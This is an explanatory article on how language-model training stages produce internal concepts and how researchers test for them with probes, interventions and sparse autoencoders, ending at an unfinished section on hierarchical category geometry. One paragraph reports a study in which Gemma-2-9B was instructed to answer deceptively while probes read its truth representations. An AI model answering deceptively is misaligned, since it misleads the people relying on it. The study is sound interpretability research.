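# How training builds hierarchical concepts inside large language models

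## How a language model is trained, from raw text to human feedback

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, which is called pretraining. All later training is called post-training, and it uses example answers, comparisons between answers, and tasks that a program can check. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that these numbers form different patterns for text about animals and text about plants, for birds and fish, and for helpful and unhelpful answers. Developers don't program these distinctions into the network; it learns them during training.

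### From text to numbers

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most developers build their vocabulary of tokens with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so that common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several. In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and explains that earlier models famously miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because the network received chunks of the word rather than individual letters.

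Each token has an arbitrary identification number and a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector's entries start out random, and training sets their values.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, computes weights for each token over that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. The second, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Attention makes a vector depend on context. The word "bank" enters with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, as Barolo explains, and by the last layer the two vectors have become very different.

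A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that after $L$ layers the vector for a token is

$$x_L = x_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector and $u_l$ is what layer $l$ added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later one, unless a later layer cancels it. The pattern of numbers in the stream at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that depth, and most of the evidence about concepts inside language models comes from measuring or altering such representations.

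*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models. The smallest has 28 layers, a stream 1,536 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens. The largest has 61 layers, a width of 6,144 and a vocabulary of 250,624.

After the final layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

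### The next-token loss and one worked prediction

Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The standard choice comes from maximum likelihood. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces this method with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If the chance of heads is $p$, the probability of that outcome is $1140\,p^{17}(1-p)^3$. This probability is about 0.001 at $p = 0.5$ and peaks at about 0.24 at $p = 0.85$, so the estimate is 0.85. Hanada adds that preferring the peak is a convention most people find natural, and that no theorem requires it.

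Training a language model applies the same idea to billions of unknowns instead of one. The unknowns are the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its layers, and developers look for the weights that make the training text most probable. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign makes lower values better. The result is the next-token loss, which is the sum over all positions of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

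Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens. After "a robin is a", the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.5, "fish" 0.3 and "tree" 0.2, and the text continues with "bird". The loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. This difference is the error signal.

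| | bird | fish | tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error signal on the logit | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Change in the logit, step of size 1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Probability after | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

One step against the error raises the probability of bird to about 0.68 and cuts the loss to about 0.38. A robin has more in common with a fish than with a tree, yet if the model had given fish 0.2 and tree 0.3, the loss would still have been 0.693. The target contains no measure of how similar one kind of thing is to another, so the loss penalises each wrong answer only by the probability it received.

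Training can't adjust a real network's logits directly, because they are computed from the weights. Backpropagation carries the error from the logits back to the weights by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output end towards the input. If $W$ is the final matrix, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ the vector of targets, the error on the last vector in the residual stream is $W^\top(p - y)$. A step against this error adds 0.5 times the row of $W$ for "bird" and subtracts 0.3 times the row for "fish" and 0.2 times the row for "tree". At each layer, from last to first, the chain rule gives the sensitivity of the loss to every weight in that layer. It also gives the error on the layer's input vector, which is used to repeat the calculation for the layer below. Because the residual stream is a sum, part of the error reaches each layer without passing through the layers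 above it.

Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss over many predictions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used about 4 million tokens for each update of their model with 7 billion weights, so one pass through its 5.93 trillion training tokens takes roughly 1.5 million updates.

### What "unsupervised" means here

In supervised learning, a person supplies the right answers. Hanada's example is a set of pictures in which someone has marked each dog with 0 and each cat with 1. In pretraining, the right answer for each prediction is the next token in the text. Some authors therefore call pretraining "unsupervised", because it needs no human labels, while others prefer "self-supervised", because the data supply the targets. The second term is more exact, because each of the trillions of tokens produces an error signal.

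Language-model pretraining trains all the layers of a network together, using the error at the output. An earlier method, also called pretraining, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised in 2006, trained the layers one at a time. Each layer learned, without labels, to model the output of the layer below, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network.

Human judgement enters pretraining through the choice of text. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers have published its data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored them for quality. Ettinger and colleagues used the results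 to decide how often each sort of page should appear, giving the training data a larger share of science and software than the web has. The topic labels affect how much text on each topic the network receives, but the network is still trained to predict the next token on every page.

Web pages make up 76.1% of the final mix, academic documents 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Most of the rest comes from mathematical pages and papers. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, where you might first look for sentences like "a robin is a bird", make up 0.04%.

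The phrase "raw text" is also not quite accurate for the newest models. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text to use alongside natural sources in pretraining, and included material written in the style of instructions and answers. A base model, which is a model after pretraining and before any further adjustment, may therefore have already been trained on many helpful answers. This makes it harder to credit a concept such as helpfulness to the later stages alone.

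### The stages after pretraining

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with responses that the developers want it to imitate. The loss is still the next-token loss, applied to the tokens of the response.

The next step in the classical sequence uses human comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The data sets are small by the standards of pretraining. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released just over 40,000 human-annotated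 samples covering science, coding and several languages. It reports that reward models trained on these samples scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two reward-model benchmarks, about ten points higher than earlier models, so even the improved models reproduce human judgements imperfectly.

The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the reward model. A program compares the model's answer to a sum with the known result, or runs the model's code against tests.

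Olmo 3 shows how much current training can differ from the classical sequence. The table gives the data for the 7-billion-weight version that its developers trained to reason at length before answering.

| Stage | One item of data | Amount | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, paper or code file | 5.93 trillion tokens | The next token |
| Midtraining | Selected text, with more mathematics, code and question-answering | 100 billion tokens | The next token |
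| Long-context extension | A long document, mixed with shorter text | 50 billion tokens | The next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A request with worked reasoning and an answer | 2.27 million examples | The next token of the response |
| Preference tuning | A request with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs | Which answer counts as better |
| Reinforcement learning | A request, with a way to score the response | 104,869 requests | The score |

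Other language models wrote much of this material. For fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues took the worked reasoning largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For the preference pairs, they treated the answer from a model with 32 billion weights as better than the answer from a related model with 0.6 billion, instead of asking annotators to choose, because they assumed the larger model would generally do better. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

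The model learned more from pairs of better and worse answers than from the better answers alone. When the researchers continued fine-tuning a development version of the model on the better answers, its average score over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained it to prefer those answers to the worse ones, the average rose to 72.9. The gap is large, though it comes from a single model of one size.

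In the last stage, the data consist of requests, and the model writes the responses itself. A mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Code is run against test cases, and small functions check whether a response follows explicit constraints in the request. General conversation has no such check, so another language model scores the response between 0 and 1.

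The order of training stages can vary. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the K2 Team started with reinforcement learning, training five separate specialist models in areas such as search and scientific reasoning. They then merged the models' weights into one network and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

Pretraining is by far the largest stage in all of these models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compares Olmo 3's 45 billion tokens of post-training data with its 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data, a ratio of about 1 to 130. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 37.5 billion and 8 trillion, or about 1 to 210. The imbalance is smaller for the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, which had 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning after 15.1 trillion of pretraining, or about 1 to 46. Token counts are only a rough guide to each stage's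 influence, since a small amount of data late in training can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

Throughout training, the signal is the identity of the next token, a preference for one answer over another, or a score. The text includes sentences about robins and birds, but the network receives them as strings to predict, like any other text. No one gives it a diagram of kinds and sub-kinds or marks part of a representation as the place for "bird" or "helpful". Since no stage names a concept as a target, we still need to explain where the concepts come from.

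## What counts as a concept, and four meanings of hierarchy

To explain where concepts come from, we need a way to tell whether a network has any. A feature is a component of a representation that varies with one property of the input, such as whether the current word names an animal. It is usually a weighted combination of many of the numbers that make up the representation.

A concept is a feature that passes three tests. In the reading test, a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's representations) must be able to detect the feature in them. In the intervention test, changing the feature while the model runs must change the model's predictions in the way the concept implies. In the generality test, the feature must appear across different wordings and languages, and across images if the model accepts them. A pattern that appears for "dog" but not for "hound" or the French "chien"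 would fail this last test.

### Reading a feature with a probe

Some definitions are less demanding. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) define a concept by a probe alone. They trained linear probes for 12 properties, including part of speech and named-entity type, on two models of the open Pythia family. For a property with several classes, a linear probe multiplies the representation by a matrix with one row per class and picks the class with the highest result. Only the differences between rows affect the choice, so a probe for $C$ classes uses at most $C-1$ directions. A probe that separates nouns, verbs and adjectives thus picks out a plane inside the representation.

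A probe can score well by memorising each word's label. If "robin" is always a noun in the training data, the probe only has to recognise the word. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a control task, where each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. They subtract the second probe's score from the first's and call the difference selectivity. If the first probe labels 90% of words correctly and the second labels 60% correctly, selectivity is 30 points.

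Even an accurate probe can mislead, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons. The probe may have found something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A flexible enough probe can exploit noise. The model's later layers may never use the property.

### When a model does not use what a probe can read

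Suppose a model represented each word by two numbers. The first is 1 for living things and the second is 1 for words that start with r, and each is 0 otherwise. The later layers compute the logit for "alive" as three times the first number and don't use the second. Whether a word starts with r passes the reading test, because a probe could read it perfectly, but fails the intervention test, because changing the second number wouldn't change any logit.

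Real networks also keep information their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes probes that predicted a property well above chance even when the property was random noise. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the directions that probes had found, measured how much performance fell, and found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance for the task.

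Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. In this setting, an existing probe detects from the model's representations whether a statement is true. The researchers split the representations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

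Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared ones, so the probe depends heavily on features the model hardly uses. This evidence comes from one probe in one model, and the gap was smaller when averaged over five resamplings of the data, with 10.5% of answers changed for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features.

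### Interventions and what they establish

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a feature that passes both tests. The researchers used probes to find a three-dimensional part of the representation that tracks where objects are. They then added a direction such as "above" and asked the model where the object was. When they added "above", the model's answer matched it in all 100 trials. But they added it at the last token, just before the model answered, so it may have made the word "above" more likely without changing how the model represented the scene.

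In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) avoided this problem by changing only the tokens of the word the model was judging. They built a direction for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposite words. Steering a word along one scale also shifted the model's judgement of it on others. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" tends to make the model describe it as soft. These shifts were larger when the two scales' directions were more closely aligned.

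*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a vector that reliably shifts behaviour gives us a way to control the model, but doesn't by itself show that the model computes with the concept we name the vector after. The vector may combine several concepts, or work through a shortcut the model does not normally use. The intervention test should therefore also check that unrelated outputs stay the same.

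### Holding across wordings and languages

The features with the strongest effect on the output are not always the most general. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared the two properties in four models. They used seven relations, including word to opposite and member to category (apple to fruit), and presented each as open-ended examples in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions.

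Two methods were used to select attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. One scrambled the examples in a prompt, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The other looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. The top five heads from the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models.

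The researchers then summed the outputs of the selected heads to make a vector for "opposite" and inserted it while Llama 3.1 70B completed an ambiguous prompt ending in "salty". Without the vector, the model gave a probability of 49% to the first piece of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest gains in probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Heads chosen for their effect | Heads chosen for stability across formats |
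|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The vectors in the middle column combine the relation with the format of the examples they came from, so French examples promote the first pieces of French words. The vectors in the right-hand column promote the same English word each time, which makes them better candidates for representing the concept "opposite". But across the experiments, their effects were usually smaller than those of the middle-column vectors when the formats matched. Passing the three tests is therefore a matter of degree, and a study that looks only for the largest effect may overlook the most general features.

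### Directions and superposition

These experiments add or remove directions because many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that the concept is present to the extent that the representation reaches along it. A representation $x$ with $n$ numbers is then a weighted sum of feature directions $f_j$:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

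where $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and is zero for most features at any one time.

In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a model may need many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra features by using directions that aren't all perpendicular. For example, two dimensions can hold three features whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction, or zero if the product is negative. If only the first feature is active, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are exact. If the first two are active, the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore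 works only if few features are active together.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Overlapping directions are hard to find by inspecting individual numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover them. Its encoder turns the representation into a much longer list $z$, whose entries researchers call latents, and its decoder rebuilds the representation from that list:

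$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero, such as one that removes negative values. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the learned direction of one latent. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, and it penalises the autoencoder for using many latents at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name each latent afterwards, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

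*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that learned features consistently scored higher than its baselines. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found that autoencoders learn features for concepts roughly in order of how often they occur in the data, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath note in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). An autoencoder may therefore have no feature for a rare species even if the network represents it.

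A crosscoder extends the method to several layers, checkpoints or models at once. It learns a single list of latents for all of them, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer, checkpoint or model. Researchers can then follow a latent from one checkpoint to the next without matching up separate lists.

### How reliable the learned features are

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak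 evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

They also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random values. Autoencoders whose latent directions had to stay close to random starting points averaged 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained ones. These restricted autoencoders also did as well as the normal ones on a test of editing some facts, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

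The "close" condition let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions did worse. In one comparison they explained 58% of the variance, while normally trained autoencoders explained 85%. On the editing test they scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. Training improves the directions, but the usual scores are a poor measure of how closely they match the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders.

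The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its random initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in these weights and found that only some latents in one autoencoder had a close counterpart in the other. Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder probably misses some of the features present. A latent is best treated as a candidate concept to be checked with the three tests.

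### Random networks and circular features

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a useful control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, which had 70 million to 7 billion weights, with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with randomized weights. In many settings the two groups had similar interpretability scores, especially for the larger models.

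Random networks pass on some of the structure of their input, including which token is present. Their latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but not in the random networks. A latent that responds to only one token fails the generality test, even if a description fits it well.

Probes need the same control. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a linear probe that recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections from a trained model. The probe explained 98.8% of the variance in the trained model and about 50% in a random network of the same design. Training explains the difference, but the result does not show that the model uses these coordinates.

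Days of the week run in a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A circle can preserve these distances, but a single direction cannot. Engels and colleagues argued in 2024 that some features of language models need more than one dimension. The definition of a concept allows a feature to be a two-dimensional component, but sparse autoencoders describe such features poorly. When Michaud and colleagues trained them on points from a circle, the latents divided it into arcs, which became shorter as the number of latents grew. One feature therefore appeared in the list as many. In one simulation of this effect, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Researchers don't yet know whether the effect is this large in real models.

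### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders have particular trouble with hierarchy. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For instance, a latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "dog" as the sum of an animal direction and a dog direction, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction uses two activations of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions would rebuild the representation just as well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "dog" latent that includes the animal direction, and an "animal" latent that is active for other animals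 but zero for dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated this with spelling. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active for most tokens beginning with s but not for "short", which had its own latent. A linear probe could still read the first letter of "short", and the model could still spell it. When the researchers removed the "short" latent, the model's score for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first took the "starts with s" direction out of that latent, removing the latent had little effect. The network still represented the first letter, but the autoencoder had included that information in the "short" latent. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

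Conversely, one general latent can replace the specific ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) considers $k$ members of a family that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. Each consists of a shared family direction plus a remainder of size $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, separate latents add $k\lambda$ to the loss. A single "fruit" latent adds $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it gives a lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. Zhang found the predicted pattern in autoencoders for Pythia-160m with families from WordNet, a database of word meanings linked by is-a relations, but not with randomised families.

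Changing the loss can reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, required the first few latents to reconstruct the representation on their own, then a longer initial part of the list, and so on up to the full list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents and $M$ is the set of list lengths. A small auxiliary term and a limit on the number of active latents complete the method. Because the short lists have to work for every input, their latents tend to be general, and absorption fell at the cost of slightly worse reconstruction. With standard autoencoders, a missing or patchy "animal" latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Probes and interventions give a better indication.

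### Four meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers use "hierarchical" for four different things when they describe neural networks.

| Meaning | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds within kinds | An owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal | Which features occur together, and how their directions relate |
| Parts within wholes | A word belongs to a phrase, and a phrase to a sentence | Probes for a word's place in the sentence |
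| Layers building on layers | A later layer combines what earlier layers computed | Representations and interventions at successive layers |
| Broad-to-fine learning | Animal and plant separate before bird and fish do | Checkpoints from the course of training |

In a hierarchy of kinds, whatever belongs to the narrower kind also belongs to the broader one. Chanin and colleagues apply this rule to features, calling one feature the parent of another if the parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a feature that is active nearly all the time would count as a parent of many unrelated features. For example, a feature for English text might be active on every mention of a dog in an English corpus, even though a dog is not a kind of English text.

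Part-whole relations differ from is-a relations, since a wing is part of an owl but not a kind of owl. Grammar also arranges words in a hierarchy. In "The small robin sings", grammarians treat "sings" as the root, with "robin" attached to it and "the" and "small" attached to "robin". A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, so "robin" has depth 1 and "small" has depth 2. Wang and colleagues probed the Pythia models for this depth, among other properties. The depths stay the same if "kettle" replaces "robin", even though a kettle is not a bird, so a network could represent this structure without representing any is-a relation.

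The third meaning of hierarchy is the order of computation within the network. Heap and colleagues compared trained and random models with the same stack of layers, and only the trained models had latents that became less tied to single tokens with depth. Many layers alone are therefore not enough to produce more abstract features.

Kinds can also be nested without network layers, learning or sentence structure. For example, Bussmann and colleagues built artificial data from a tree of features in which a child was active only when its parent was. They made each input, a list of 20 numbers, by adding the directions of the active features.

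Broad-to-fine learning is about the order in which a network learns concepts. A network could learn "dog" and "cat" before "animal" and still end up with both nested under "animal". The finished network does not show which it learned first, so the evidence has to come from checkpoints saved during training.

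## How kinds of things are arranged in a model, and why word statistics produce the arrangement

If a language model has concepts for "animal", "bird" and "owl", the arrangement of their directions may reflect how these kinds are related. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) worked out how the directions should be arranged if each concept can be strengthened without changing the others. They then looked for this arrangement in two open models, using more than 900 categories from WordNet.

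### A kind as a vector

Park and colleagues studied the last step of the network, where the final matrix produces the logits. Each row of this matrix is the output vector of one token. If $h$ is the last vector in the residual stream and $g_y$ is the output vector of token $y$, the token's logit is the dot product $h \cdot g_y$. Adding a vector $v$ to $h$ therefore changes the logit by $v \cdot g_y$, whatever text came before.

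They define the vector for "animal" as one that, when added, makes animal words more probable compared with other words without changing the odds between any two animal words. If it also favoured dogs over owls, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "dog". Adding it also shouldn't change properties that vary independently of being an animal, such as the language of the output.

Adding $v$ changes the log odds between "dog" and "owl" by $v \cdot (g_{dog} - g_{owl})$. This change must be zero for the odds to stay the same, so "dog" and "owl" have the same dot product with $v$, and so does every other animal word. By the same reasoning, all non-animal words share a value, which can be set to zero by choosing a suitable origin. An ideal animal vector therefore has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. Park and colleagues expect real models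 to come close to this without reaching it. The linear representation hypothesis specifies only a direction for a concept, but the shared value for animal words also gives the vector a natural length.

With lengths, subtraction makes sense. The vector for "bird" minus the vector for "animal" is the step from parent to child. It separates birds from other animals and has no effect on words for anything else. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds between birds and other animals, so the step has to be perpendicular to the animal vector:

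$$\ell_{animal} \cdot (\ell_{bird} - \ell_{animal}) = 0.$$

The difference between "bird" and "fish" must be perpendicular to "animal" for the same reason. Suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "bird" is (2, 1, 0) and "fish" is (2, 0, 1). To steer the model from bird to fish, we add (0, −1, 1). The first number stays at 2, so the model is as likely as before to mention an animal. If "bird" were (3, 1, 0), steering from bird to fish would lower the first number from 3 to 2 and make the model less likely to mention an animal. Orthogonality would therefore let researchers change one level of a hierarchy without changing the level above.

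A model represents a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each alternative. Three alternatives make a triangle and four make a tetrahedron, as long as the model can give them any mixture of probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on a single line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds between mammal and bird. The animal vector is perpendicular to the triangle, and a smaller shape for kinds of mammal extends in its own separate directions.

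### Perpendicular in which coordinates?

A model's behaviour doesn't determine which of its vectors are perpendicular. Doubling the first number in every output vector and halving the first number in $h$ leaves all the logits unchanged. But the perpendicular output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular. Any claim about angles therefore needs a reason for preferring one set of coordinates.

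Park and colleagues whiten the output vectors. They subtract the vocabulary's average vector and rescale the result so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Three of the four researchers had argued earlier that, in these coordinates, concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, are perpendicular. When they only subtracted the average, the steps in Gemma were no longer perpendicular to the parent vectors.

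### The WordNet tests

The main tests used Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion weights, a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and output vectors of 2,048 numbers. Park and colleagues kept every WordNet category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, choosing a direction along which those words score high on average and vary little. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1 and a non-member 0, the remaining 30% of words scored close to 1 in most categories, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words' scores fell to about 0. The vector for a parent category was nearly perpendicular to the step from parent to child. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

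They also calculated how adding the difference between two parent categories to $h$ changes the logits. The table shows the average change in the logit difference between pairs of words, with the standard deviation over pairs.

| Difference added | Change between the parents | Contrast inside one parent | Change within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
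| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, moving from plant to animal hardly favours reptiles over mammals or mammals over reptiles, but the odds between individual words do change. For a pair of words one standard deviation from the average, they change by a factor of more than three. The change in each logit does not depend on the text, so these figures follow from the geometry of the output vectors alone and don't show how the model would continue a particular passage. The vectors came from complete word lists, which include the words being compared.

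### What appears without any meaning

In the blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this geometry appears almost everywhere. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same perpendicular pattern and polytopes. Both also appeared when they replaced Gemma's trained output vectors with random ones. They also found "joy" roughly perpendicular to "sadness", though they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

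Their explanation relies on the number of dimensions and on whitening, which pushes the output vectors towards being perpendicular to one another. The cosine between two random $n$-dimensional vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B. In a space this large, a few vectors will almost always form the corners of a polytope, whatever they stand for, so the polytopes are not evidence of meaning.

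The argument about parent and child needs another ingredient. If the vectors for parent and child were merely unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step would be −0.71, because the step contains the parent with a minus sign. A value near zero comes from averaging over shared words. Take any two words with vectors $a$ and $b$ of the same length and let their category's vector be the average, $(a+b)/2$. The step from the category to its member $a$ is $(a-b)/2$, and

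$$\frac{a+b}{2} \cdot \frac{a-b}{2} = \frac{|a|^2 - |b|^2}{4} = 0.$$

The result is zero for bird and fish, and also for sandwich and Tuesday. Golechha and colleagues make this point with six letters whose vectors are perpendicular, three of which they call "bleggs". They add those three vectors to form the category. For unit vectors, this gives −2, not the zero they report. Using the average instead of the sum gives zero.

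Park and colleagues had found the same problem with their shuffled vectors and tried to remove it by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the child's sample contains words missing from the parent's. The cosine then fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. Simple averaging predicts a drop of about this size for the shuffled vectors. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, independent 70% samples of mutually perpendicular vectors give −0.24. The real words of a category therefore share something that random words lack. Golechha and colleagues do not discuss this separate-sample control.

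Sibling categories give clearer evidence of hierarchy. "Bird" and "mammal" have similar vectors in Gemma, as they should if both contain the animal vector, and across WordNet, categories that are closer together have more similar vectors. After shuffling, siblings became almost perpendicular, while parents and children stayed similar because they share words. The similarity between siblings therefore can't come from the number of dimensions or from overlapping word lists. Because of the objection, the polytopes and the orthogonality on complete word lists no longer count as evidence, but the hierarchy is still visible in which categories have similar vectors. Joy and sadness are both emotions, and Park and colleagues' theory does not require the vectors for two kinds of emotion to point in opposite directions.

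### Inner layers and longer names

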